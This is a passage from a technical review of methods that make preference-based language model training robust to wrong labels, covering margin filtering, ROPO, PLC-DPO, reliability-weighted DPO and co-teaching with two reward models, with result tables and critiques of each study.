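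They filtered pairs by the Bradley-Terry probability σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which they call the confidence and compute from the gold model's scores. They didn't replace the pairs they removed, because collecting new ones is expensive in practice. Each increase of 0.1 in the confidence threshold removed almost another 20% of the pairs.

A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the data but still raised the win rate under stochastic and Gaussian noise at every noise level on both tasks. A threshold of 0.99, which requires a reward gap of about 4.6, left too little data and hurt performance under every kind of noise. Filtering didn't help against random label flips.

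With stochastic noise on summaries, when 20% of all labels are wrong, a pair exactly at the threshold of 0.8 has an 18% chance of a wrong label, and the chance drops quickly for wider gaps. When 40% are wrong, γ is 3.9, and the chance is 41% at the threshold and still 22% at a gap of 5. The filter therefore removes a smaller proportion of the errors when the noise is heavy. But the damage curve is steepest there, so a modest reduction in errors helps more, which may be why filtering helped at every noise level.

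### Why the filter missed random flips

The failure on random flips is odd, because the correct labels came from the gold model. Read literally, the confidence formula describes a signed filter in which a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a margin of zero. With 1,000 pairs and 20% random flips, that threshold would remove the 200 mislabeled pairs and keep the other 800. It would work just as well on the other two kinds of noise.

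Gao and colleagues write that a threshold of 0.5 removes nothing, and they found that when labels were flipped at random, filtering left the share of wrong labels unchanged at every threshold. Both facts make sense if they computed the confidence for whichever response had the higher gold score, regardless of the recorded label, which would make the method a gap filter. This is an inference from their formula and results, since they don't state it, but a signed filter could not have produced those results.

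Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to the randomness of the flips. This explanation is right for a gap filter, but their result doesn't rule out that a reward model could find random mistakes.

Real labels would be harder even for a perfect filter. In this experiment, the response with the higher score is always the correct choice, however small the gap. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider people whose honest choices vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A label that contradicts the scores may then be a flip or a sincere minority opinion. Suppose that a filter knows the true margin m and has to decide from one label whether somebody reversed it, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. Luo and colleagues prove that its error rate can't be lower than

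1 / (1 + e^|m|).

This is 38% at a margin of 0.5, 20% at 1.39 and 5% at 3. They also show that finding every flip among n pairs requires margins on the order of log n, which is about 9 for 10,000 pairs. This limit comes from having only one label per pair, so a better reward model can't remove it.

### One model in three roles

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the same gold model determines which response is better, filters the pairs and scores the trained policy. In practice, developers have no such model, so their filter has to estimate which pairs have small reward gaps and will sometimes be wrong. The gains at a threshold of 0.8 are therefore a best case for filtering by gap size.

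The design also can't reveal bias in the filter. If the gold model overrates long responses, the longer response in a pair will tend to count as correct, and the filter will favour pairs with a large difference in length. A policy that has learned to write needlessly long responses will then win more comparisons, so all the experiment's metrics will look good despite the bias.

In one of Wu's experiments, this kind of circular scoring was misleading. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used a reward model trained on corrupted labels to choose the best from samples of increasing size. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the choices. When half of the training labels had been swapped, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, even though the corrupted model's scores kept rising with the number of candidates. Its scores also correlated more strongly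 with length (0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels).

Gao and colleagues also used only one training method, one family of fairly small models and one kind of noise at a time. They expect the results to carry over to other methods and models, but did not test this.

### Filters that are not the gold model

No published study appears to repeat this experiment directly with an imperfect outside reward model as the filter. The closest studies each change something else as well.

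*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses separate models for filtering and evaluation. A small language model scores both responses in each pair, and the researchers keep the pairs with the largest absolute difference in score. They train a larger model on these pairs and evaluate it with a gold reward model. The small models had 125 million or 500 million parameters, and the larger ones 1.3 billion or 7 billion. On helpfulness data, keeping only the top 30% of pairs gave clearly the best results. So a gap filter can work without the gold scores, even when it discards most of the data. However, the small model also supplied the labels, so the experiment shows that dropping a labeler's own close calls helps, which is easier than finding mistakes in someone else's labels.

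Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) come closer to that harder problem in *RLTHF*. They had GPT-4o label the pairs in HH-RLHF and TL;DR and treated the human labels as correct, so the errors were an AI judge's real mistakes instead of planted ones. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and ranked the pairs by signed margin. Most labels at the top of the ranking agreed with the human ones, and agreement fell towards the bottom. Even a reward model trained on the faulty labels could therefore help locate many of the errors.

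Xu and colleagues also tested whether that ranking could improve the reward model. They repeatedly retrained the model on a selection that favoured high-margin pairs. One version used no human help. In the other, people relabelled some of the doubtful pairs in each round, amounting to 4% of a working sample that made up a quarter of the dataset. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with human preferences on separate test pairs.

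| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| After five rounds, no human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| After five rounds, with human labels | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Five rounds of selection without new labels changed almost nothing, because the selected pairs held no new evidence about where GPT-4o was wrong. The human labels added that evidence, but they helped this much only because Xu and colleagues also repeated each corrected pair four times and left out more of the doubtful pairs. When they did neither, accuracy ended at 75.8% on HH-RLHF and 76.0% on TL;DR even with the human labels, because a few corrections made little difference among so many uncorrected errors.

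A reward model trained on other data would not inherit GPT-4o's mistakes in this way, but its margins may not be reliable either. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs selected for their large margins under one strong reward model. Many of these pairs were ambiguous when scored by a second reward model with similar performance on a public leaderboard. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore remove different pairs depending on which model supplied the scores.

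Deng and colleagues also point out that selecting large margins favours pairs whose scoring error happened to be positive. They see this as an advantage because noise otherwise weakens the preferences that a policy learns. It also means that the pairs an imperfect filter keeps are less clear-cut than their scores suggest. Deng and colleagues' own method combines several sources of scores and gives a pair low priority if its margin is small according to any one of them.

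Training the filter on the suspect data also makes a fixed threshold unreliable, because swapped labels shrink the reward margins. In Wu's experiments, randomly swapping 16% of the labels halved the average margin of an 86-million-parameter model, while a 2-billion-parameter model reached that point at 33%. A pair with a margin of 2 has a confidence of 0.88 and passes a threshold of 0.8. If the margin halves to 1, the confidence drops to 0.73 and the filter removes the pair, even though the pair and its label are unchanged. The same threshold therefore discards more correct labels as the training data get worse. In the same experiments, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10% swaps, so a developer who monitors only accuracy may not notice the problem.

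## Artificially corrupted labels: a model filtering by its own training loss

A separate reward model requires extra computation and may be unreliable on subjects its training data covered poorly. Liang and colleagues give both reasons for designing ROPO so that the policy evaluates its own training data.

### How ROPO chooses pairs

ROPO starts from a weighting problem. Each of N pairs gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and the aim is to find the policy and the weights that minimise

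(1/N) Σ wᵢℓᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢ = (1 − ρ)N,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on pair i and ρ is the share of the data to discard. Without the constraint, setting every weight to zero would be a perfect solution.

The problem allows fractional weights, but Liang and colleagues prove that the best solution has none, as long as no two losses are equal. Suppose two pairs have losses of 0.3 and 1.2 and a weight of 0.5 each. Together they add 0.75 to the total. Moving all the weight to the first pair satisfies the same constraint and adds only 0.3. Shifting weight this way lowers the total whenever a pair has a weight below 1 and a pair with a higher loss has a weight above 0. The best solution therefore gives a weight of 1 to the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 to the rest. Small-loss selection follows from how the problem is set up, so the theorem is not evidence that the labels with high losses are wrong.

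ROPO alternates between two steps. It trains the policy with the sample weights fixed, then recomputes the losses with the policy fixed and discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. A discarded pair can return later if its loss falls.

### A loss that discounts contradicted pairs

The filter only works if flipped pairs keep a high loss. DPO's weighting works against this by pushing the policy to fit the pairs it contradicts. ROPO replaces DPO's weight σ(−m) with

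4α/(1 + α)² × σ(−m) × (1 + ασ(m)).

The last factor shrinks as the policy contradicts the label more strongly, and the fraction at the front scales the maximum to 1. The main experiments use α = 14, which gives these weights:

| Implicit margin | DPO weight | ROPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −5.86 | 0.997 | 0.26 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 5.86 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

Under ROPO, the policy learns most from pairs on which it is undecided. ROPO only partly suppresses contradicted pairs, because their weight never falls below about 0.25. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the labels were wrong, the wrong ones supplied 71% of the total weight under DPO. Under ROPO they supply 33%, still more than their share of the data.

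The loss that produces these weights is the DPO loss plus α times σ(−m), all multiplied by the fraction above. Here σ(−m) is the probability the policy gives to the opposite label.

### Why ordinary DPO separates the pairs poorly

If 60% of people prefer the better response in each pair and 30% of the labels are flipped, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives the better response a probability of 54%. The expected value of the added term is instead linear in that probability, so its minimum is at 0 or 1. At any flip rate below one half, the policy minimises the term by giving the better response a probability of 1.

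A policy trained with DPO must be within 4 points of its optimum before its losses are a reliable guide to which labels are flipped, because that optimum, 54%, is only 4 points above one half. A policy that misses it by more may favour the worse response, and then the flipped label has the lower loss. With the added term, the optimum is 100%, and Liang and colleagues prove that any error below 50 points is harmless.

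In this example, both conditions hold exactly when the policy favours the better response. An untrained policy starts at 50% under either loss, so the added term gives it no initial advantage. With the added term, training keeps moving the policy further from 50%, whereas under DPO it stops 4 points beyond it.

The added term doesn't change how the filter ranks pairs, either. Both parts of the loss fall as the margin rises, so for any given policy, filtering by ROPO's loss removes the same pairs as filtering by the DPO loss. Any improvement has to come from the policy that training produces.

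Liang and colleagues measured that improvement with Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on the TL;DR summaries. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, about 34% had flipped labels after the policy trained with DPO and 60% after it trained with ROPO. If the overall flip rate was 20%, removing those pairs would leave 16.5% of the remaining labels flipped with DPO and 10% with ROPO. Under DPO, the losses of flipped and unflipped pairs moved closer together in the second epoch (a full pass through the data), as expected if the policy was memorising labels.

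Like removing pairs, the added term turns a 60% preference into a certainty, even when no labels are wrong. Partly for this reason, Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss, which produces softer preferences. They write that these softer preferences could help to avoid discrimination against minorities.

### Replacing the discarded pairs

Removing a pair also removes its prompt, which may be useful even if the label is wrong. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination. ROPO therefore uses the policy to generate three new responses to the prompt of each discarded pair. It matches each new response with each of the two original ones, always labels the original as better, and adds the resulting pair with the lowest loss to the training data.

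This step, called rejection sampling in the paper, assumes that the original responses are better than the policy's own, which becomes less likely as the policy improves. The candidate with the lowest loss is also the one whose label best matches the policy's existing preferences, so training on it may teach the policy little. If those preferences are wrong, it adds to the confirmation bias.

### ROPO's results

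Liang and colleagues tested two open models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on three datasets. The labels in UltraFeedback (about 64,000 prompts) and Alpaca Comparison (52,000) come from GPT-4's scores of responses from several models, while the labels in TL;DR come from humans. The researchers flipped 20% or 40% of the labels at random, and chose nearly all of the settings on data without added flips. GPT-4 also judged the results, comparing the dialogue policies with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 prompts, and the summaries with TL;DR's chosen summaries on 500 posts. Ties counted as half a win.

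| Dataset and model | DPO, 0% | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | ROPO, 0% | ROPO, 20% | ROPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Mistral | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| Alpaca, Mistral | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| Alpaca, Llama | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| TL;DR, Mistral | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
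| TL;DR, Llama | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered ROPO's score by at most 3.4 points and DPO's by between 4 and 22. ROPO also scored higher than DPO without any added flips, by as much as 22 points on the summaries. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the datasets already contained many errors.

The timing suggests that filtering was not the main cause of ROPO's advantage over DPO. With 20% of the TL;DR labels flipped, Mistral's win rate under DPO fell from 56.8% after the first epoch to 48.6% after the third, while under ROPO it rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. ROPO was already 12 points ahead after one epoch, when the policy had had little time to become a good filter. The ablation, which adds ROPO's components one at a time for Mistral on UltraFeedback, also suggests this.

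| Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| With the modified loss | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With the loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With the loss, filtering and new pairs | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

At a flip rate of 40%, the modified loss adds 3.7 points and filtering adds a further 1.7. At 20%, the gains are 1.4 and 0.6. These figures don't support Liang and colleagues' claim that filtering is the most effective part of their method. With 805 test prompts, a win rate near 88% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the gains from filtering could be chance. The first DPO figure, 90.6% without added flips, is a published result for another group's model, Zephyr-7B-β, so that comparison involves more than the choice of loss.

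Liang and colleagues also tried removing 10% or 30% of the pairs. Removing 20% or 30% worked better than removing 10%, and they recommend 20% because larger cuts risk losing too much good data.

### Lowest margins against random removal

The ablation compares filtering with no filtering, so the two conditions differ in how many training pairs remain as well as which ones. Training on fewer pairs could help by itself, for instance by reducing overfitting. Removing the same number of pairs at random controls for this. If a margin filter does no better than random removal, its margins are not useful for choosing which pairs to drop.

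Jia, Yang and colleagues made this comparison in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, with DPO on UltraFeedback. From the 256 pairs in each update, they removed either the 5% or 10% with the lowest implicit margins or the same share at random. The run used about 29,000 pairs, fewer than the dataset holds, so the policy had probably not trained on a pair before the filter scored it. Memorisation should therefore have interfered less than in ROPO's three epochs.

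In 20% or 40% of the pairs, they replaced the chosen response with a rejected response to a different prompt, and the rejected response with a chosen response to yet another prompt. This goes further than flipping labels, because neither response then answers the prompt and the label favours what is probably the worse-written one.

The table shows how often the policy's implicit margin agreed with the label on separate, uncorrupted test pairs at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

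| Pairs removed | Clean data | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 50.1% | 43.0% |
| Random 5% | 54.5% | 50.1% | 42.3% |
| Random 10% | 54.2% | 50.2% | 43.3% |
| Lowest-margin 5% | 55.6% | 53.5% | 46.8% |
| Lowest-margin 10% | 56.5% | 54.4% | 48.6% |

Random removal changed accuracy by less than a point. Removing the lowest-margin 10% of pairs beat random removal by 2.3 points on clean data, 4.3 points with 20% of labels corrupted and 5.3 points with 40% corrupted, so the margins identified harmful pairs in this experiment. The benefit came mostly late in training. On clean data, accuracy without a filter averaged 56.1% over the run but ended at 53.9%, while accuracy with the lowest-margin 10% removed averaged 56.5% and ended at 56.5%.

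With 40% of the labels corrupted, the policy scored below the 50% that guessing would achieve, even with the better filter. Removing 20% or 40% of the pairs by margin helped further, but larger random cuts did not help nearly as much.

The gains didn't carry over to other tests. On the part of RewardBench 2 that checks whether a model can tell which response follows precise instructions, ordinary DPO scored 49.4% after training on clean data. Removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins lowered the score to 46.1%, while random removal lowered it to 48.1%. With 40% of labels corrupted, the scores were 56.4% without a filter, 50.5% with the margin filter and 56.0% with random removal. Two other instruction-following benchmarks showed little difference.

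Jia and colleagues' own method removes pairs whose effect on the policy opposes the average effect of the other pairs in the same update. At 40% corruption, it had the highest accuracy on the UltraFeedback test pairs (52.0%) but the lowest score on RewardBench 2 (45.6%). Oddly, ordinary DPO scored higher on RewardBench 2 after training on more corrupted data. This may be because UltraFeedback's labels often reward something other than following precise instructions. If so, a filter that strengthens the dataset's main pattern would make the policy worse at following them.

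At least one training method, a DPO variant called P2-DPO, already filters by margin as a routine step. It keeps the pairs in the central 95% of the margin distribution, so it drops both the pairs whose labels the filtering model most strongly supports and those whose labels it most strongly contradicts.

### Correcting or discounting pairs

Several methods from 2026 use the implicit margin without removing pairs. wDPO corrects a small number of pairs and caps extreme losses. With a hard cap of 2, for example, a pair would stop affecting the policy once its margin fell below −1.85, because its loss would stay at 2. A later revision of wDPO, *CompassDPO* (2026), focuses on safety training and still uses the implicit margin to regulate how much unreliable pairs affect each update.

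A policy trained with a robust loss can also serve as a filter. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reports that its trained model identified some labels in widely used datasets as wrong, and that removing them improved the results of several training methods.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, allow for three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the pair is effectively a tie. They first standardise the implicit margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. The result, z, gives each possibility a score:

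- clean: z/τ₁
- flipped: −z/τ₁
- tied: −|z|/τ₂

The constants τ₁ and τ₂ control how sharply the scores respond to the margin. The method adds a starting value to each score and converts the three into weights that sum to 1. With equal starting values and τ₁ = τ₂ = 1, a pair with z = −2 gets a weight of 0.96 for "flipped" and 0.02 for each of the other two possibilities. A pair with z = 0 gets one third for each. The method uses these weights to combine the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Early in training, and whenever no possibility stands out, the method stays close to ordinary DPO.

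Because the average margin is subtracted, "flipped" doesn't always mean that the policy disagrees with the label. If the average margin and standard deviation are both 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −0.5. With the same constants, that pair's largest weight (0.58) goes to "flipped", although its margin is positive and the policy therefore agrees with the label.

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO with Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets of fairly clean preferences, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k. They measured its average win rate over three benchmarks against DPO trained on the same data. With no added flips, the win rates were 50.0% and 50.9%, almost no gain over DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, they were 72.3% and 69.5%. ROPO reached 69.3% and 68.7% at that flip rate, but its win rate on Nectar-60k with no added flips was only 25.9%.

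Reversal seems to matter more than the treatment of ties. In a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback without added flips, the full method averaged 59.0% against DPO. The average fell to 57.6% without the tie option and to 51.6% without reversal. A version that only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs reached 53.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, and one of the averaged benchmarks has only 80 prompts.

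Luo and colleagues instead estimate how reliable each label is. If p = σ(m) is the policy's probability for the label, their reliability-weighted DPO replaces p in the loss with

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p).

A weight of w = 1 gives ordinary DPO, w = 0 reverses the label, and w = 0.5 makes the expression equal one half for any policy, so the pair has no effect. Luo and colleagues estimate the weights during training and penalize lowering them. They divide each margin by a measure of the margins' spread but don't subtract the average, so a negative value still means the policy contradicts the label.

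In the language-model experiments, the first update leaves the weight at 1 unless the scaled margin is below −0.85. At −2 the weight becomes 0.66, and it approaches 0.57 as the margin falls further. Later updates can lower the weight again, but in these experiments it stays above 0.5, so the method never reverses a label. A pair's influence can fall much more than its weight. If the spread is 1, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.66 cuts the influence of a pair with a margin of −2 from 0.88 to 0.09.

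Luo and colleagues compared this method with PLC-DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and two passes through the data. A Skywork reward model judged responses to 2,000 prompts. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the data without added flips, averaged over three runs. The last two rows show the share of each method's total correction (the weight it moved towards the reversed label) that fell on pairs whose labels had actually been flipped.

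| | 0% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, win rate | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| PLC-DPO, win rate | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO, win rate | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| PLC-DPO, correction on flipped pairs | – | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO, correction on flipped pairs | – | 26% | 43% | 51% |

The two methods have almost the same win rates, although PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. A high win rate on corrupted data is therefore weak evidence that a method found the wrong labels. Both methods also beat DPO without added flips, so part of their benefit may come from restraining the policy in general. A useful control would assign the same weights to pairs at random, which is equivalent to random removal.

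Cho and colleagues' measurements are more favourable to PLC-DPO. At a flip rate of 20%, the average weight for "flipped" was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others, so flipped pairs received about 38% of that weight. They accumulated these figures over the whole run, while Luo and colleagues recomputed theirs from the final policy, which had been trained on every pair twice and may have fitted many of the wrong labels.

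Reliability-weighted DPO was more selective but far from accurate. It lowered the weights of 30–31% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the others. Among 1,000 pairs with 200 flipped labels, it would lower the weights of about 60 flipped pairs and 100 correctly labelled ones.

### Errors with a pattern

A policy resists random flips fairly easily, because correct labels on similar pairs outnumber them. But people's mistakes often follow a pattern. Suppose the shorter response is better in 1,000 pairs, but annotators who favour length choose the longer one in 600 of them. A policy trained on these labels learns to prefer length, so the 600 wrong labels get positive margins and the 400 correct ones get negative margins. Removing every pair with a negative margin then raises the share of wrong labels from 60% to 100%.

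Luo and colleagues simulated a milder version with a simple linear model in which 10% to 40% of the labels were wrong. They measured error as the angle between the preference the model learned and the true one. Training on the correct labels gave an error of 9 degrees. With random flips, ordinary DPO had an error of about 22 degrees. When the flips followed a feature unrelated to quality, the error was 34 degrees, and reliability weighting reduced it only to 32. Their proof that the method finds flipped labels assumes that the first DPO fit points in nearly the right direction. They note that flips that depend on a feature can break this assumption even when most labels are correct.

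The method worked much better when only 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong and every error fell on a clear-cut pair. In that case, it found 95% of the flipped labels and wrongly marked 0.8% of the correct ones.

An evaluation can also miss patterned errors when it shares the judgments behind them, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4's scores determined the labels in two of ROPO's three datasets, and GPT-4 then judged the trained policies. Cho and colleagues checked PLC-DPO's decisions against a reward model and found that it often rejected the labels of pairs PLC-DPO treated as flipped. But the same reward model had determined most of their win rates. They acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the policy and the frozen model it started from make the same systematic errors.

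## Artificially corrupted labels: models selecting pairs for one another

A model that filters its own training data discards the labels that could correct its mistakes. A second model with different mistakes would keep some of those labels. Several methods therefore train two or more models side by side and use each one's losses to choose training data for another.

### Co-teaching

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) introduced the technique for image classification. Two networks with the same design start from different random weights. For each batch of 128 images, both networks compute the loss on every image, and each then updates on the images that had the lowest loss under the other. Over the first ten epochs, the share of images they drop rises from zero to the share of wrong labels, which the experiments treat as known.

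Han and colleagues argue that a single network's selection errors feed back into it and accumulate, whereas two networks filter out different errors. They compare this to students finding mistakes more easily in a classmate's exam than in their own. They offer no theoretical guarantee, but the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, 250 of them mislabelled, shows how the exchange could work. Suppose models A and B are each right on 80% of the pairs, and each removes the pairs whose labels it contradicts. The table counts the labels in B's training data that contradict B's current scores.

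| B trains on | Labels that contradict B | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 350 | 150 (43%) |
| Pairs selected by B | 0 | – |
| Pairs selected by A, independent errors | 160 | 120 (75%) |
| Pairs selected by A, same errors as B | 0 | – |

These labels can reverse B's preferences. B's own filter removes all of them, while A's filter keeps 160, three quarters of which are correct. But if A makes the same mistakes as B, it selects the same pairs and the exchange adds nothing.

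Han and colleagues compared co-teaching with a single network that trains on its own low-loss examples. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Wrong labels | No selection | Own selection | Peer selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all other classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread over all other classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, all in one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

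Preference labels resemble those in the last row, because a pair has only one possible wrong label. With 45% of labels wrong in this way, the correct label is only 10 percentage points more common than the wrong one. In the second row, the correct label is 44 points more common than any single wrong label. Peer selection helped most in the last row, which is the harder case.

On handwritten digits with errors spread over all classes, peer selection was 0.6 to 1.3 points more accurate even though the two methods selected equally clean data, so cleaner data doesn't explain all of the gain. Accuracy also depends heavily on the share of each batch dropped. When 45% of digit labels were switched to one other class, accuracy was 88% when the networks dropped 45% of each batch, 98% when they dropped 56% and 69% when they dropped 68%.

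### When both models share a bias

Two networks that train on each other's selections gradually become alike. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019) found that the difference between the outputs of two co-taught networks shrank during training, and *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?* (2022) also found that the networks grew more consistent with each other. Once the networks are alike, co-teaching works much as if each network chose its own training examples. Yu, Han and colleagues compare them to two students who are both good at mathematics and weak at literature, and who make no progress in literature by studying together.

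As a remedy, Yu and colleagues use only the examples on which the networks' predictions differ, and have the networks exchange the low-loss examples among those. On a set of photographs in 200 classes, with 50% of the labels wrong at random, accuracy was 35.5% with self-selection, 37.1% with co-teaching and 41.2% with the remedy. When 45% of the labels were wrong, with each class mislabeled as only one other class, the remedy was slightly less accurate than co-teaching (26.5% against 27.4%).

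This rule would be quite aggressive if applied to preference pairs. If two models disagree about a pair, exactly one of them contradicts the pair's label. Each model would therefore train mainly on labels that it contradicts and the other model agrees with. In the example above, these labels are the most informative, but a quarter of them are wrong.

Different starting weights also don't protect against a bias in the labels, such as a preference for longer responses. Both models can learn the bias and pass the same wrong labels to each other.

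### Two reward models

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, apply co-teaching to preference data under the name Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM). They train two reward models from the small open model Llama-3.2-3B. In each batch, both models rank the pairs by loss, and each model then trains on the pairs that had the lowest loss under the other. CRM also sorts the dataset by reward margin before each epoch, so that training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. At the end, the researchers keep whichever model does better on held-out data.

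The filter removes 20% of pairs when no flips are added, 20% when 20% of the labels are flipped, and 30% when 40% are flipped. At the 40% flip rate, even a filter that removed only flipped pairs would leave 14% of the remaining labels flipped.

Zhang and colleagues sort the pairs to keep the two reward models at a similar level, because they think a large difference in ability would make the exchange less useful. Yu and colleagues' advice to keep the networks different can also be right, because the exchange works best when the models are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. CRM's two models start from the same pretrained model, so they probably share some mistakes from the beginning. But they train for only two epochs, compared with 200 in the image experiments, so they have less time to become alike.

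Sorting also changes which pairs the filter removes. If the batches follow the sorted order, as the published algorithm implies, each batch contains pairs with similar margins. Removing 30% of every batch then discards many easy, correctly labeled pairs and keeps 70% of the pairs at the bottom of the ranking, where most of the flipped labels should be. A single cut across the whole dataset would remove more flipped labels.

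### Own selection, peer selection and no selection

The paper's most useful comparison separates these components. For every result in it, Zhang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF with 40% of the labels flipped and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models score the better of two responses higher.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All pairs, unsorted | 64.42% |
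| Filtering by the model's own loss | 67.56% |
| All pairs, sorted from easy to hard | 71.50% |
| Peer selection, unsorted | 72.25% |
| Peer selection, sorted (full CRM) | 74.36% |

Peer selection beat self-selection by 4.7 points without sorting and by 6.8 points with it. Self-selection beat ordinary training by 3.1 points, but the paper doesn't say whether self-selection also sorted the pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe it as using the model's own feedback instead of the peer's, which suggests that everything else, including sorting, stayed the same. If so, the right baseline is sorted training without a filter. Compared with that, filtering by the model's own loss lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while peer selection raised it by 2.9. If self-selection didn't sort the pairs, the baseline is ordinary training, and self-selection raised accuracy by 3.1 points and peer selection by 7.8.

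Peer selection therefore ranks above self-selection regardless of this detail, but the case for self-selection depends on it. Zhang and colleagues attribute self-selection's weakness to confirmation bias. The scores have no error bars, and the 7-point gain from sorting alone is surprising, because the reward models have learned nothing from the labels when CRM first sorts the pairs.

Another experiment suggests that the filter's accuracy explains only part of CRM's advantage. With 40% of the labels flipped, Zhang and colleagues measured how many of the flipped labels were among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. The share was 83% of the flipped labels for CRM and 78% for a reward model trained on all the pairs. In a set of 1,000 pairs, removing the 400 with the highest loss would leave 68 flipped labels with CRM and 88 with the ordinary model.

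Having two models at the end doesn't explain CRM's gains either. Without added flips, CRM's two models scored 76.4% and 77.6% on RewardBench when scored separately, while an ensemble of two independently trained reward models scored 68.8% and one ordinary model scored 66.5%. CRM needs more computation, though. In a test with another model family, training two 3-billion-parameter models with CRM took 2.6 times as much computation as training one, but gave better results than a single 7-billion-parameter model (77.2% against 73.0%).

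### Which comparisons improved

The overall scores hide large differences between types of question. The table shows results for reward models trained on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped. The hard chat category includes many comparisons in which the worse response looks better at first sight.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | CRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.4% | 85.2% |
| Hard chat | 44.1% | 34.9% |
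| Safety | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| Reasoning | 72.5% | 86.2% |
| Overall | 64.4% | 74.4% |

Most of the improvement is in reasoning, which covers mathematics and programming, although HH-RLHF is about helpfulness and harmlessness. CRM did worse than ordinary training on safety and hard chat. With the four categories weighted equally, ordinary training scores 67.3% and CRM 68.8%, a gain of 1.5 points instead of 9.9. The ablation used the overall scores, so its differences may also come largely from reasoning.

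On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, CRM raised accuracy from 60.0% to 61.1% at this flip rate. The gains were larger with no added flips (68.1% to 72.4%) and with 20% flipped (66.5% to 70.4%). HH-RLHF's existing wrong labels also affect this test, so the results may understate the improvement.

The trade-off was sharper with UltraFeedback as the training data. Without added flips, CRM raised accuracy on reasoning from 74.7% to 84.3% but lowered it on safety from 68.7% to 56.3%. With 20% of labels flipped, it lowered safety accuracy from 76.5% to 57.3%. Using a second model to select pairs didn't prevent the loss in either case. One possible reason is that UltraFeedback mostly rewards full, helpful answers, so both models flag pairs as mislabelled when a refusal is correctly labelled as better.

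### Win rates of the trained policies

Zhang and colleagues also tested policies. They first trained reward models on HH-RLHF without added flips and used them for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with reference responses on 300 prompts. On helpfulness, the policy trained with CRM won 44% of comparisons, and the policy trained with an ordinary reward model won 32%. The win rates were 55% and 40% on harmlessness, and 51% and 31% on summaries. Ties were common and don't count as wins here.

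CRM can also train two policies with DPO and use their implicit margins to select pairs. The table lists the share of wins for ordinary DPO first, then for CRM.

| Labels flipped | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80%, 84% | 65%, 73% | 51%, 52% |
| 20% | 77%, 82% | 63%, 73% | 40%, 48% |
| 40% | 70%, 80% | 61%, 71% | 29%, 43% |

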